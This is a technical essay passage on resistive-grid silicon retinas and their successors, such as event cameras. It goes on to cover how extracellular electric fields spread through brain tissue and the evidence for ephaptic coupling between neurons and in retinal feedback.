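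Her chips also reproduced some visual illusions. People see a grey square on black as brighter than an identical square on white, and the two squares gave outputs of opposite sign. The output also showed Mach bands, the extra bright and dark bands that people see where a gradual ramp in brightness begins and ends.

The published edge curve comes from a single pixel, so it doesn't show the effect of differences between transistors. Mahowald (1991), in *Silicon retina with adaptive photoreceptors*, read out a whole row of pixels at once with an edge of the same contrast across it, and these differences hid the edge. The edge became visible only after she subtracted, off the chip, the row's response to a blank field.

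### A grid that acts back on its receptors

Mahowald's second design dealt with the weak signal by making the receptors far more sensitive, and it used the grid to stop them from saturating. An amplifier in each receptor holds a control voltage W at the value needed to supply the current set by the light. Capacitor C₁ connects W to the receptor's output, and capacitor C₂ connects W to the grid. If neighbouring receptors raise the grid's voltage, C₂ pushes W up, and the receptor's output has to fall by C₂/C₁ times the grid's rise to bring W back.

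That ratio is H from the previous section. On a test chip, Mahowald estimated C₂ at 422 femtofarads and C₁ at 70, so H was about 6. The effective leak, G(1 + H), is then about 7G, which reduces a space constant of 5 nodes to 1.9. Mahowald describes the receptors as actively absorbing the signal that spreads past them.

Her measurements fit this account well. With the grid side of C₂ held still, as when a small spot of light falls on one receptor, the output changed by 430 millivolts for each 2.7-fold change in light. With C₂ tied to the receptor's own output, as when the whole field brightens and the grid follows, it changed by 61 millivolts. The ratio of these gains is 7, which equals 1 + H, although each gain was about 20% higher than the value calculated from the estimated capacitances.

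This arrangement amplifies the differences between transistors along with the image. Mahowald therefore added a slow leakage path inside each receptor, which returns its output to a standard level over some seconds, whatever the light. This removes both fixed errors and unchanging images. In the 1991 comparison, the edge was obvious in the chip's unprocessed output. When Mahowald took away a picture of Abraham Lincoln that the chip had adapted to, a negative afterimage remained.

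The grid's voltage reaches the receptors only through C₂, so a designer can set the strength of this feedback or leave it out, as in the 1988 chip. In the living retina, horizontal cells also feed back onto the cones, the receptors for daylight. Mahowald attributed this feedback to a chemical transmitter, but physiologists have since proposed an ephaptic contribution, discussed in the next section.

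### Two grids in place of one

Moini (1997), in *Mahowald and Mead's silicon retina*, treats the 1988 chip as a simple version of a design that other groups built with two smoothing networks of different reach. Boahen and Andreou's retina, one of the two-network designs, has a grid of "cones" as well as a grid of "horizontal cells", since gap junctions also couple cones to each other in the living retina. Signals spread farther in the horizontal cell grid than in the cone grid. Each cone excites the horizontal cell beneath it, which inhibits the cone in return. Excitation is stronger than inhibition near a spot of light but weaker farther away, because inhibition spreads more widely.

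Write I for the light at each point, I_C and I_H for the currents that represent the two kinds of cell, and *g* and *h* for the strength of coupling within the cone grid and the horizontal grid. For small differences between neighbours, Kirchhoff's law gives

I_H = I + g∇²I_C
I_C = I_u − h∇²I_H

where I_u is a constant. Substituting the second equation into the first leaves

λ∇²∇²I_H + I_H = I, with λ = gh

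This is the biharmonic equation, which also describes a thin elastic plate. A single leaky grid balances staying close to the input against keeping the slope of the result small. The coupled grids keep its curvature small instead, so they preserve a steady slope but smooth out bumps. The horizontal cells hold the smoothed image and the cones hold its Laplacian, which is large at edges, so the same circuit both smooths the image and finds edges.

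The space constant is now λ^(1/4). For stripes, the smooth approximation multiplies contrast by 1/(1 + λk⁴), where the single grid has 1/(1 + L²k²). With a space constant of 5 nodes in both cases, the results are:

| Distance between stripes (nodes) | Contrast kept by a single grid | Contrast kept by the horizontal cells | Cone response, relative to its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 99% | 20% |
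| 31 | 49% | 49% | 100% |
| 10 | 9% | 1% | 20% |

The horizontal cells separate coarse patterns from fine ones more cleanly than a single grid does. The cones respond best to patterns of one scale and lose both broader and finer ones.

Boahen and Andreou put 90 by 92 pixels on a chip of 6.8 by 6.9 millimetres. They wanted its output to depend directly on contrast rather than on its logarithm, because a logarithm compresses large signals more than small ones and so makes noise more prominent. They therefore let the horizontal cells control the coupling between cones. In brighter light, the cones share more of their current with each other, and each cone's sensitivity falls accordingly.

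As a side effect, this changed the size of the neighbourhood. If *g* grows in proportion to the light, so does λ, and the space constant should grow as the fourth root of the light, or by a factor of 1.8 for every tenfold increase. A separate test chip with a single row of 25 pixels showed the receptive field (the area that affects one cell) roughly doubling for every tenfold increase in light. Boahen and Andreou attribute the discrepancy to a second-order effect in one of the transistors. The trend is the opposite of that in a living retina, where, according to Mahowald, receptors average over a larger area in dim light, when there are few photons and the noise is worst.

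*A silicon retina that reproduces signals in the optic nerve* (Zaghloul and Boahen, 2006) lists this drift among the faults of earlier chips. In the retina it describes, the horizontal cells adjust both the cones' leak and the coupling between cones. The spread depends on the ratio of the two, so it stays constant while the sensitivity changes. The companion theory paper, *Optic Nerve Signals in a Neuromorphic Chip I* (Zaghloul, 2004), shows that the sensitivity of such a pair of grids is proportional to the ratio of their space constants.

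Zaghloul and Boahen's chip models the inner retina as well as the outer. Its 13 cell types include amacrine cells, one type of which forms another grid with its own gap junctions. The chip has 5,760 light sensors and 3,600 spiking ganglion cells on a piece of silicon 3.5 by 3.3 millimetres. The ganglion cells are of the four types that supply most of the visual input to the primate cortex. They responded to moving patterns much as cat ganglion cells do, at least up to about 10 cycles per second, and a simple filter recovered a recognizable face from their spikes. The chip consumed 62.7 milliwatts, which is about 1,000 times as much per ganglion cell as a rabbit's retina uses, and about a hundredth of what Zaghloul and Boahen estimated a microprocessor of the time would use for the same job.

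Zaghloul and Boahen had good reason to average their results over columns of cells. Currents in nominally identical transistors varied by 20 to 25%, and 2,035 of the 3,600 ganglion cells did not fire at all in a test with a drifting pattern. In bright light, many of the others fired in synchrony. They attribute this to cross-talk between the silicon neurons, which they call "ephatic interactions". This cross-talk, a fault that distorted the output, is the only thing on the chip that they likened to ephaptic coupling. The grids that spread signals on purpose represent gap junctions.

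### Grids that break at edges

Smoothing removes noise but also blurs the boundaries between objects. The saturating resistors described earlier reduce the blur by limiting the current across a large step, but they don't eliminate it. To reduce it further, John Harris, Christof Koch and Jin Luo used a circuit element called a resistive fuse in *A Two-Dimensional Analog VLSI Circuit for Detecting Discontinuities in Early Vision* (1990). The fuse acts as a resistor up to a threshold voltage T and stops conducting above it. Unlike a household fuse, it recovers when the voltage drops.

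The voltages in an ordinary resistive grid settle at the values that minimize a sum. Each node contributes a term G·(V − V_in)², which penalizes departures from the input, and each resistor contributes a term (ΔV)²/R, which penalizes differences between neighbours. If any connection can break, replacing its term with a fixed penalty α, then breaking it lowers the sum when (ΔV)²/R is greater than α, so the threshold for |ΔV| is T = √(αR). The grid then divides the image into smooth regions with sharp borders, and the broken connections mark the borders.

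Unlike an ordinary grid, this one can have more than one stable state for the same input. In a long row with L = 5 and a single input step of height S, smoothing spreads the step over many nodes while all the connections hold, so the resistor at the boundary has only about a tenth of S across it. It breaks when S exceeds 10T. Each side then settles at its own level, leaving the full S across the gap, so the resistor does not reconnect until S falls below T. For any step between T and 10T, whether the row shows an edge depends on earlier input. A designer has to manage this, for instance by starting with weak coupling and strengthening it gradually.

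Harris, Koch and Luo's 20 by 20 pixel chip used a fuse circuit to smooth noisy data while preserving the steps in it. Mahowald also used a fuse circuit, in a chip that estimated depth from the two slightly different images of a pair of eyes. Voltages in that chip's analog layer represented depth, and voltage spreading across the layer filled in surfaces.

### Grids that estimate motion

A grid can also fill in a quantity that no single pixel is able to measure. Let I_x and I_y be the slope of the brightness in the two directions and I_t its rate of change in time. If a pattern moves without changing its brightness, its velocity (u, v) satisfies

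I_x·u + I_y·v + I_t = 0

This is one equation for two unknowns. Someone looking at a moving straight edge through a small hole has the same difficulty, because motion along the edge changes nothing in view. The usual remedy is to assume that neighbouring points move at similar velocities and look for the smoothest pattern of velocities that roughly satisfies the equation everywhere.

Hutchinson, Koch, Luo and Mead showed in *Computing Motion Using Analog and Binary Resistive Networks* (1988) that resistive grids can solve this problem. They used one grid for *u* and another for *v*. Writing λ here for the weight given to smoothness, the condition at each node of the first grid is

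λ∇²u = I_x²·u + I_x·I_y·v + I_x·I_t

The left side is the lateral current. On the right, I_x² acts as the leak conductance, the middle term links the two grids, and the last term is a current that other circuits inject. The leak differs from pixel to pixel and changes with the image. Where the brightness varies steeply, the leak is strong and the local measurement dominates. On a blank wall there is no leak, so the velocity spreads in from the nearest detail. Binary switches between nodes, which act as fuses, let the velocity change abruptly at the outline of a moving object.

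Hutchinson and colleagues presented these networks as designs that ordinary chip manufacturing could produce. The grid is the same kind of circuit as in a retina, but its voltages represent speed.

### Grids that run for a set time

The remaining use has no leak. Fernández-Berni and Carmona-Galán's chip, which has 176 by 144 pixels, produces a Gaussian blur by letting charge spread between pixels for a chosen time and then disconnecting them. A single transistor joins each pair of neighbours. Its resistance is nominally 85 kilohms but can be anywhere from 49 to 148 kilohms depending on the batch, so they calibrated the chip by measuring how quickly charge moved between two neighbouring pixels in the upper left corner and two in the upper right. The time constants were 72.4 and 69.8 nanoseconds.

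Runs of 20 nanoseconds to 1.5 microseconds gave blurs with widths of 0.75 to 6.5 pixels. The typical error, measured against exact Gaussian filters applied by computer to the same image, stayed below 2%. Individual pixels could be off by much more, up to 25% after the shortest run. For wide blurs, most of the error was noise from reading the image off the chip.

### Where vision chips use grids now

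Most sensors descended from the silicon retina have no resistive grid. The best known are event cameras (also called dynamic vision sensors). As *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) explains, each pixel takes the logarithm of the light, as in Mead and Mahowald's retina, but compares it with the pixel's own earlier value instead of with neighbouring pixels. When the change passes a threshold, the pixel sends out an event with its position, the time to the microsecond, and whether the light rose or fell. Pixels send nothing when the light doesn't change. The camera doesn't need frames, and pixels don't have to wait for one another.

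*Event-based Vision* (2019) traces this design to a frame-based silicon retina. Engineers moved from there to independent pixels deliberately. According to Tonic's *Rethinking the Way our Cameras See*, part of the documentation for a software library, they dropped the comparison between centre and surround because it needed sophisticated circuits in every pixel, whereas each pixel can detect change over time on its own. *Neuromorphic Computing and Sensing in Space* (2022) adds that the early retinas were demonstrations, not intended for use as cameras. Mismatch was probably another reason, because a fixed offset in a receptor spoils a comparison with its neighbours but cancels when the pixel's current signal is compared with an earlier one.

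Without a surround, event cameras send redundant data. When a cloud passes or a lamp flickers, every pixel sends events that carry much the same information. In *Utility and Feasibility of a Center Surround Event Camera* (2022), Delbruck, Li and colleagues proposed restoring the surround with a network of plain polysilicon resistors that smooths the signal across pixels. Each pixel then responds to changes in the difference between its own signal and the smoothed one. They had not built a finished sensor, but their simulations suggest that the camera would send far fewer events for broad, gradual patterns and more for fine detail.

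Other proposals produce the surround without a grid. *IRIS* (2022) proposes scattering some of each region's surround pixels among the pixels of neighbouring regions and wiring them together, which is the point-to-point approach that Mahowald rejected as wasteful. The proposal relies on modern sensors having spare pixels and room for complex routing. *Neural Ganglion Sensors* (2025) describes a more general event camera in which a pixel responds to a weighted sum over a small square of pixels. With a weight of 1 for the pixel itself, surrounding weights of 0 give an ordinary event camera, and surrounding weights that add up to −1 give a centre-surround cell. Training can fit the weights to a task. A passive grid is much less flexible because its weights always fall off with distance in roughly the same way, and only the space constant is adjustable.

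Some research chips still use grids. Lewandowski, Marcireau and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Silicon Retina on Pixel Processor Array*, compared their work with six earlier sensors. Three of those sensors filter in space, and all three use a diffusive grid. The other three detect only changes over time and have no spatial filter. Lewandowski and colleagues also note that most commercial event cameras omit spatial filtering.

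Lewandowski and colleagues run their own retina model on SCAMP-5, a chip with 256 by 256 pixels, each of which contains a small analog processor and connects to its four neighbours. The chip has a built-in resistive network, which the retina program uses for three separate blurs, one for the centre, one for the surround and one for a signal that adjusts sensitivity to local contrast. They found that blurring with the network added negligible noise, but the chip's arithmetic was noisy enough that they had to simplify several other parts of the model. The program uses the network only when it needs a blur, whereas the coupling in the 1988 retina was always on.

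To test whether the extra processing is worthwhile, they simulated both kinds of event stream from the same videos and trained the same small neural network on each. The retina's stream had about 47% fewer events. The network trained on it was worse at reconstructing the original brightness but better at predicting where people would look, with a 13% lower error score. Both simulations were free of noise. The retina model also differs from an event camera in its contrast control and its spiking cells, so the results can't be attributed to the grid alone.

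Speed is no longer much of a reason to build a resistive-grid chip. The same retina model, with digital filters in place of the grid, processes more than 30,000 frames a second on a laptop's graphics chip, not counting the time to move data in and out. SCAMP-5 processes about 10,000 when nothing has to leave the chip, but it uses less than a watt. Lewandowski and colleagues put the digital version's power consumption at about 80 times as much.

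## How current spreads through brain tissue and acts on neurons

The grid equations apply Ohm's law and Kirchhoff's current law at separate nodes. In brain tissue, current can flow in any direction through the fluid between cells, so physiologists apply the same two laws at every point of a continuous volume. They use the result to predict how large a voltage a neuron produces at a given distance. Researchers have to test by experiment whether other neurons respond to voltages that small, and most of these experiments use slices of rodent or ferret brain kept alive in a dish.

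### The voltage around a neuron

Write φ for the voltage in the fluid and σ for the conductivity of the tissue. By Ohm's law, current flows towards lower voltage, and its density is σ times the slope of φ. By Kirchhoff's law, the current that leaves a small box of tissue through its sides equals the current that cells release inside it. Together these give

∇·(σ∇φ) = −I_v

where I_v is the current that crosses cell membranes into the fluid, per unit of volume. It is negative at a sink. Ness, Halnes and colleagues (2020), in *Computing extracellular electric potentials from neuronal simulations*, derive this equation from the movements of individual ions. To reach it they have to leave out diffusion, which they expect to affect the voltage only over seconds to minutes, or in disorders that change ion concentrations drastically.

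The point-source formula given earlier, φ = I/(4πσr), follows from the same two laws. A current I spreads evenly over a sphere of radius r, whose area is 4πr², so the electric field there is I/(4πσr²). Adding up the field from far away in to r gives the voltage.

A current of one nanoampere in tissue with a conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre produces a voltage of 2.7 microvolts and a field of about 0.027 volts per metre at a distance of 100 micrometres. (One volt per metre equals one millivolt per millimetre, the unit many physiologists use.) Most of the experiments described below found effects starting at about 0.5 to 1 volt per metre, which is 20 to 40 times stronger.

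A lone source is an idealization, because a neuron's return current balances its sink at every moment. Some of the return current passes through channels. The rest is capacitive: positive charge gathering on the inner face of the membrane drives an equal amount away from the outer face, so current leaves the surface although no ion has crossed. Far from the cell, the 1/r terms therefore cancel. For a sink and a source of strength I a distance d apart, what remains is

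φ ≈ I·d·cos θ / (4πσR²)

where R is the distance from their midpoint and θ the angle from the line that joins them. With one nanoampere and a separation of 300 micrometres, the voltage one millimetre away along that line is 0.08 microvolts, against 0.27 for a lone source. At two millimetres it is 0.02. Directly to the side it is zero. More complicated arrangements of sinks and sources add terms that fall off faster still.

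None of these equations contains a time derivative, so the voltage everywhere depends only on the membrane currents at that moment. This partly relies on ignoring how changing electric and magnetic fields generate each other, which *LFPy* describes as safe below a few thousand hertz, the range of neural signals. It also assumes that charge does not build up in the fluid. In salt water with a conductivity of 1.5 siemens per metre, excess charge disperses in about half a nanosecond, while even a spike lasts around a millisecond. *Electrodiffusion Models of Axon and Extracellular Space Using the Poisson-Nernst-Planck Equations* (2019) describes the solution as a stationary state for whatever currents are flowing.

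### How resistive and how uniform cortex is

The salt solution that bathes a slice conducts at about 1.5 siemens per metre, and fluid fills about a fifth of the tissue, which gives the figure of 0.3 siemens per metre. Current also has to detour around cells, which should lower the conductivity somewhat, but values fitted to slices of rat cortex range from 0.26 to 0.4.

For about thirty years, physiologists have disagreed over whether the conductivity of brain tissue depends on frequency. If it does, the tissue distorts signals as they spread, and the voltage depends on past currents as well as present ones. Miceli, Ness and colleagues (2017), in *Impedance Spectrum in Cortical Tissue*, trace part of the disagreement to electrodes. One study had found that conductivity rose strongly with frequency below 100 hertz, but it used the same two electrodes to inject current and measure voltage, and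 the boundary between metal and salt solution distorts measurements made this way. A later study used separate electrodes for each and found almost no dependence between 10 and 5,000 hertz. Critics replied that its electrodes were three millimetres apart and carried microamperes, far more current than any neuron produces, and that such large currents might hide the effect.

Miceli and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement at the scale of a neuron. They placed a slice of rat cortex on an array of 60 electrodes and lowered a glass pipette into it, with the tip 100 or 125 micrometres from the nearest electrode. They then injected currents of 0.175 to 0.5 nanoamperes at frequencies from 5 to 500 hertz. The tissue's conductivity hardly changed across those frequencies.

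Bedard, Gomes and colleagues (2014), in *Microscale impedance measurements suggest that ionic diffusion is implicated*, had reached the opposite conclusion by injecting current into a neuron and recording outside it. They found that the medium strongly weakens fast signals and behaves like something between a resistor and a capacitor. Barbour (2017), in *Analysis of Claims that the Brain Extracellular Impedance Is High and Non-resistive*, objects that the current must first cross the neuron's membrane, which has a large impedance. He argues that the group modelled the membrane inaccurately and so attributed some of its impedance to the fluid. Their later work put the fluid's impedance at about a thousand times the usual value. This is hard to believe, because spikes would then look about as large outside a neuron as inside it, and electrodes do not record such large spikes outside neurons.

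Models treat brain tissue as uniform mainly for convenience. *Discrepancies between Multi-Electrode LFP and CSD Phase-Patterns* points out that grey matter, white matter, the fluid around the brain and bone all conduct differently, and that current may flow more easily along the layers of cortex than across them, or the reverse. Models that ignore these differences still predict local field potentials well. A brain slice in a dish departs more obviously from a uniform medium because the glass beneath it does not conduct. If the tissue and bath have equal conductivity, the voltage a source produces at the glass is twice what the formula for an infinite medium gives.

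### How an outside voltage acts on a membrane

Voltages in the fluid around neurons are so small compared with the roughly 70 millivolts across a resting membrane that modellers usually compute a neuron's currents as if the outside voltage did not exist, then calculate the voltage those currents produce. This method, which Ness and colleagues describe as standard practice, leaves out by design any back-action of the outside voltage on the neuron.

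If the fluid all round a neuron rose by one millivolt, the inside would rise by one millivolt too, and the voltage across the membrane would stay as it was. Back-action therefore needs a difference in outside voltage along the cell, which pushes one end towards firing and the other away from it. For a straight, passive cable of length ℓ lying along a uniform field E, the cable equation gives a steady shift at the two ends of

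ΔV_m = ± E·L·tanh(ℓ/2L)

where L is again the space constant, this time as a physical length. Take L as half a millimetre and a field of one volt per metre. A cable one millimetre long shifts by 0.38 millivolts at its ends. One that is a fifth as long shifts by 0.1. Real neurons branch and taper, but the dependence on length and direction carries over. Fröhlich and Schmidt (2013), in *Rational design of transcranial current stimulation (TCS) through mechanistic insights*, describe large pyramidal cells as much more susceptible to fields than inhibitory cells with compact, symmetrical shapes, and the effect also depends on the angle between field and cell.

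A resting neuron needs a rise of roughly 25 millivolts to fire, so a shift of 0.4 millivolts cannot trigger a spike. It can, however, change the timing of a spike that was going to occur anyway. If synaptic input brings the membrane to threshold by raising it 10 millivolts over 100 milliseconds, the voltage climbs by 0.1 millivolts per millisecond, and an extra half millivolt makes the neuron fire 5 milliseconds earlier. If the same climb took only 10 milliseconds, the extra half millivolt would make it fire half a millisecond earlier.

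### Fields applied to single cells

Anastassiou's team tested this in 2011 with pyramidal cells in slices of rat cortex. The team blocked the synapses with drugs, and gap junctions are rare in these cells at the age studied. One pipette, 50 to 150 micrometres from the cell body, released an oscillating current into the fluid. Other pipettes recorded the voltage inside the cell and at several points just outside it. A current of 100 nanoamperes at one hertz changed the outside voltage by 0.28 millivolts on average and produced a field of about 3 volts per metre. The point-source formula gives 0.27 millivolts and 2.7 volts per metre at 100 micrometres, so the tissue behaved much as the theory predicts. The voltage across the membrane changed by 0.16 millivolts, and by nearly as much at 100 hertz.

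The team then injected a steady current into 25 cells to make them fire two to four times a second. The field changed the timing of the spikes but not their number, so that they fell more often at one phase of the oscillation. At one hertz, a field of 0.74 volts per metre was enough to produce a statistically clear effect, but at 30 hertz only the strongest field, about 5.6 volts per metre, did so. Four neighbouring cells recorded together all tended to fire at the same phase, though no synapse linked them. Fields in a healthy brain "may easily exceed two to three volts per meter", according to Anastassiou in Caltech's account, and can reach 100 during a seizure.

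The effect was real but modest. In the one-hertz field, spike timing went from 0.05 at the weakest setting to 0.15 at the strongest, on a scale where 0 means spikes are spread evenly over the cycle and 1 means they all fall at one phase. The cells also had unusually little electrical noise, around 0.2 to 0.4 millivolts without synaptic input, which a neuron in a working brain receives all the time.

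Cells differ in which fields they follow. Hunt and MacIver cite work on rodent and human cortex in which pyramidal cells followed both slow and fast fields, while two classes of inhibitory cell followed mainly fast ones. This is slightly hard to reconcile with the 2011 result, in which the pyramidal cells' response weakened as frequency rose.

Two neurons may also affect each other without a larger group of cells, if they are close enough. *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons* simulates the inside of the cells, their membranes and the space outside them together. When the zones where spikes begin in two simulated pyramidal cells are one micrometre apart, the firing of one cell alters the spike timing of the other. Most pairs of neurons in cortex are farther apart than this. Similar coupling may occur in the living cerebellum. *Coordination of spike timing among the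 neurons of the cerebellum* found that Purkinje cells, the large output cells of the cerebellar cortex, fire within half a millisecond of each other more often than expected by chance, and attributes some of the spikes to ephaptic coupling.

### Fields applied to networks

A network may respond to a field that would barely affect a single cell, because the field acts on many cells at once and the synapses between them pass the effect on. Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick tested for this effect in *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity* (2010). They used slices of ferret visual cortex, which in a suitable bath produce the slow rhythm of deep sleep, with bursts of activity (Up states) between silences (Down states). Steady fields of 0.5 to 4 volts per metre sped up the rhythm by shortening the Down states, according to *Effects of weak transcranial alternating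 current stimulation on brain activity*, a review of animal studies. Oscillating fields close to the slice's own frequency made the bursts more regular, as did a field with a waveform recorded from a living animal.

In the more telling part of the study, a computer followed the slice's spiking and continuously applied a field derived from it. The rhythm became more regular when the field had the sign that the brain's own field would have, and the intervals between bursts varied more when the sign was reversed. Ole Paulsen, a Cambridge neuroscientist not involved in the study, told Scientific American in *Cortical Call Out* that the reversed field was the important test because it shows that the slice's own field has an effect.

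That slightly overstates the result, because the computer added a second field rather than measuring the slice's own field and cancelling it. The added field was uniform across the tissue and about as strong as the field in an intact ferret brain. The experiment shows that a feedback loop of natural strength would change the rhythm. A thin slice in a conducting bath is a poor place to measure how strong the loop is in the whole brain, and Joseph Francis, who had studied similar feedback in the hippocampus, said in the same article that the feedback's role in normal function remained to be determined.

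Later work in living ferrets used weaker fields than these. *Transcranial alternating current stimulation entrains alpha oscillations by preferential phase synchronization* reports that fields under 0.5 volts per metre, again applied by a stimulator, synchronized neurons in three animals.

### Activity that crosses a cut

If neurons can recruit one another through their electric field alone, activity should be able to cross a gap across which no cells touch. Dominique Durand's laboratory at Case Western Reserve University reported this in *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically* (Chiang et al., 2019). Slices of mouse hippocampus produced slow waves, less than one a second, that travelled at about 0.1 metres per second. In *Neural WiFi*, Durand describes how the group ruled out other explanations. The waves continued after the group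 blocked synapses and after it blocked gap junctions, and they moved too fast to be carried by a diffusing chemical. When the group cut the slice all the way through, waves still crossed as long as the gap was no wider than 400 micrometres.

The field spreads without delay, but the wave travels at only 0.1 metres per second because each new stretch of cells has to reach threshold and fire before it adds its own current to the field. The wave takes about 4 milliseconds to travel 400 micrometres, whereas the field spans a gap of that width at once.

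The group also built what Durand calls a field clamp, in which electrodes measured the field in the tissue and a circuit applied an opposing field to hold the total at zero. The waves stopped where the clamp acted. Applied fields of 1 to 5 volts per metre, the range the group had measured in the waves, changed the waves' speed, and suitably placed electrodes could start a wave. The clamp comes much closer than Fröhlich and McCormick's feedback to showing what is lost when the field is removed, but it works by passing current through the tissue, and that current also acts on the cells.

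In the 2011 experiment, a field could shift the timing of a spike but not cause one, whereas in the hippocampus it seems to recruit cells that would otherwise have stayed silent. The difference may be due to the parallel, tightly packed arrangement of hippocampal neurons and to how close they already are to threshold when a wave arrives. Durand reports that other scientists and reviewers met the idea with disbelief. Christof Koch, a co-author of the 2011 study, questioned the statistics and the size of the effect in a 2020 interview that Hunt and Jones quote. Hunt and Jones answer that a fluke is unlikely because so many different studies now agree. It would be stronger evidence if other laboratories could repeat the cut and the clamp.

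The cut experiment has some independent support. In *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021) divided a slice of cortex rather than hippocampus, used glutamate to set the pace of slow oscillations in one piece, and watched the piece next to it. The field from one network influenced the timing of the other in a way consistent with interacting electric dipoles. The tissue itself produced the field, which answers the complaint about stimulators, but the effect was on synchrony and not on whether the second piece was active at all.

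In living animals, the evidence that activity can cross a cut in brain tissue comes from induced seizures. *Epileptic activity propagation by electric field coupling* describes four anaesthetized rats given a convulsant drug in the hippocampus. After the cut, 54% of the spikes seen between seizures still crossed it, mostly the tall, brief ones, at an average speed of 0.087 metres per second. Seizures produce abnormally strong fields, so this is weak evidence about an ordinary brain.

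### Fields inferred from recordings

Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller make the largest claims for the role of electric fields in healthy, behaving animals, but their studies did not manipulate any fields. *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation* (Pinotsis and Miller, 2023) reanalysed recordings from two monkeys. Each monkey saw a target at one of six positions, remembered the position for 750 milliseconds, and then looked towards it. Arrays of 32 electrodes, 400 micrometres apart, recorded local field potentials in two areas that control eye movements.

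Pinotsis and Miller first estimated the average membrane voltage with a model of the neural population that treats the electrodes as if they stood in a row. A second model, which treats the parallel branches of the pyramidal cells as one large cylinder, computed the field that this activity would produce outside the cells. To represent ephaptic coupling, they then added the outside voltage to the membrane voltage in the population model and tested whether the model fitted the recordings better. They also used Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one signal's past helps predict a second signal better than the second signal's own past does alone. They concluded that information passed from fields to neurons in both areas. The two areas also represented the remembered positions similarly in the computed fields, but not in the raw recordings. In *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory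 network formation*, they call the influence "causative" and compare the field to the conductor of an orchestra.

The method cannot establish that the field controls neural activity, because the field is computed from the same recordings as the activity. It pools many cells and so has less noise, which can help to predict the population's next state even if the field does not act on it. Pinotsis and Miller also need the field to change slowly compared with the activity that it is supposed to control. In earlier work they found that the computed fields were steadier from trial to trial than the neural activity, but averaging alone could produce this. Their theoretical argument is weaker still. In volume conductor theory, the quasi-static approximation means that the field follows the currents at once and has no slow dynamics of its own, but they take it to mean that the field relaxes slowly.

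Pinotsis and Miller (2026) next studied why the power of cortical oscillations varies from trial to trial even when the animal does the same thing. The usual explanations are changes in arousal chemicals or in the excitability of cortex. In *Ephaptic coupling can explain variability in neural activity*, they applied a similar model to recordings from the prefrontal cortex. They estimated that fields influenced neurons more strongly than neurons influenced fields, and that the strength of the coupling rose and fell with the power of the oscillations. They describe this as circular causality. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that a Granger causality analysis again strongly favoured the field.

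The field exists only because of the membrane currents and would vanish with them, so the asymmetry makes more sense as a statement about prediction than it does taken literally. The correlation with power is open to the same doubt, because stronger oscillations mean larger local field potentials, and the model derives its field from those. The study does yield a testable prediction that cancelling the field with a clamp during the memory delay should reduce the variation between trials.

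### The by-product objection

Someone who thinks electric fields are a by-product of brain activity, as heart sounds are of the heartbeat, can accept nearly all of the slice results. A field must shift the voltage across a membrane by some amount, but on this view the brain would work the same without that shift.

An electric field could affect a rhythm shared by many neurons even if its effect can't be seen in any single cell. The field shifts a cell's voltage by a few tenths of a millivolt, far less than synaptic input does, which is one argument for ignoring it. But noise in different neurons is partly independent, whereas a field pushes all the cells that lie along it in the same direction. If a thousand neurons each have 0.4 millivolts of independent noise, the noise in their average is about 0.013 millivolts, so a common shift of 0.1 millivolts is much larger than the noise.

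The other argument, that synaptic input alone could explain the timing of spikes, is harder to answer. A strong field arises when many synapses are active together, so neurons in a strong field are also receiving strong, synchronized synaptic input. Their spikes would therefore be synchronized with the local field potential even if the field had no effect on them. More accurate recordings do not help, because both explanations predict the same recordings. Only an experiment that removes the field and leaves the synapses working can distinguish them, and so far this has been done only in slices. Durand himself writes that the role of self-propagating waves in normal brain activity is "still a mystery".

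Electric fields of natural strength can alter the timing of spikes and the regularity of slow rhythms, and in the hippocampus they can probably carry a wave. But no one has yet shown that cancelling an animal's own field changes what it perceives, remembers or decides.

### Horizontal cells and cones

In the retina, an ephaptic effect may serve a specific function. Horizontal cells inhibit cones, which helps later retinal cells respond to contrast. Cones release glutamate continuously in darkness and release less of it in light. When light falls on the cones surrounding a given cone, the horizontal cells become more negative inside, and the central cone releases more glutamate, as if its own light had dimmed. Mahowald, who copied this feedback in silicon, took it to be chemical, but physiologists have argued for decades about how the signal gets from the horizontal cell back to the cone.

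On the ephaptic account, a horizontal cell's effect on a cone depends on the shape of the contact between them. The tips of the horizontal cell's branches sit in a deep pocket in the base of the cone, close to the calcium channels that control glutamate release. The tips contain hemichannels, which are half gap junctions that open into the fluid instead of into another cell. Current flows from the pocket through the hemichannels into the horizontal cell, and is replaced by current from outside the pocket. The replacement current enters along a very narrow path with a high resistance, so the fluid deep in the pocket is at a slightly negative voltage. When the horizontal cell becomes more negative, it draws more current and the pocket becomes more negative too. A more negative voltage outside the cone affects its calcium channels in the same way as a more positive voltage inside, so the channels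 open further and the cone releases more glutamate.

This differs from volume conduction in cortex because the current follows a narrow path. Using round figures only to show scale, 100 picoamperes through a path of 50 megohms would produce 5 millivolts. In open tissue, the same current produces about a quarter of a microvolt at 100 micrometres.

Maarten Kamermans and colleagues argued for hemichannels in 2001, when they found that carbenoxolone, a drug that blocks these channels, abolished the feedback in fish. Carbenoxolone has other effects, including on calcium channels, so this result was only suggestive. The genetic evidence is better, since zebrafish that lack one of the hemichannel proteins have weaker feedback, though they still have some.

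The main rival account is that horizontal cells could control the cone's calcium channels through protons, by making the pocket more or less acidic, since acidity inhibits those channels. In support of this, adding a strong pH buffer such as HEPES to the bath removes the feedback, and Richard Kramer's group, using a fluorescent pH sensor on zebrafish cones, saw the pocket become less acidic when horizontal cells became more negative. Defenders of the ephaptic account reply that HEPES can acidify the inside of horizontal cells and close their hemichannels, in which case the buffer experiment would not distinguish the two accounts.

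The oldest proposal is that horizontal cells release GABA, the most common inhibitory transmitter, directly onto cones. Many horizontal cells do contain GABA, but in a number of species the feedback continues when drugs block GABA receptors. In a more recent version, based on 2019 work in mice, GABA acts on the horizontal cell's own receptors. These let bicarbonate through, which changes the acidity of the pocket, so GABA and protons would be part of the same mechanism.

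The electrical and chemical accounts can also be combined. In 2014 Kamermans's group reported two components of feedback in fish. One had no measurable synaptic delay, which fits an electrical effect and is hard to explain chemically. The other had a time constant of about 200 milliseconds and depended on the release of ATP, whose breakdown products keep the pocket acidic. Physiologists have not settled how much each mechanism contributes, and the answer may differ between fish and mammals.

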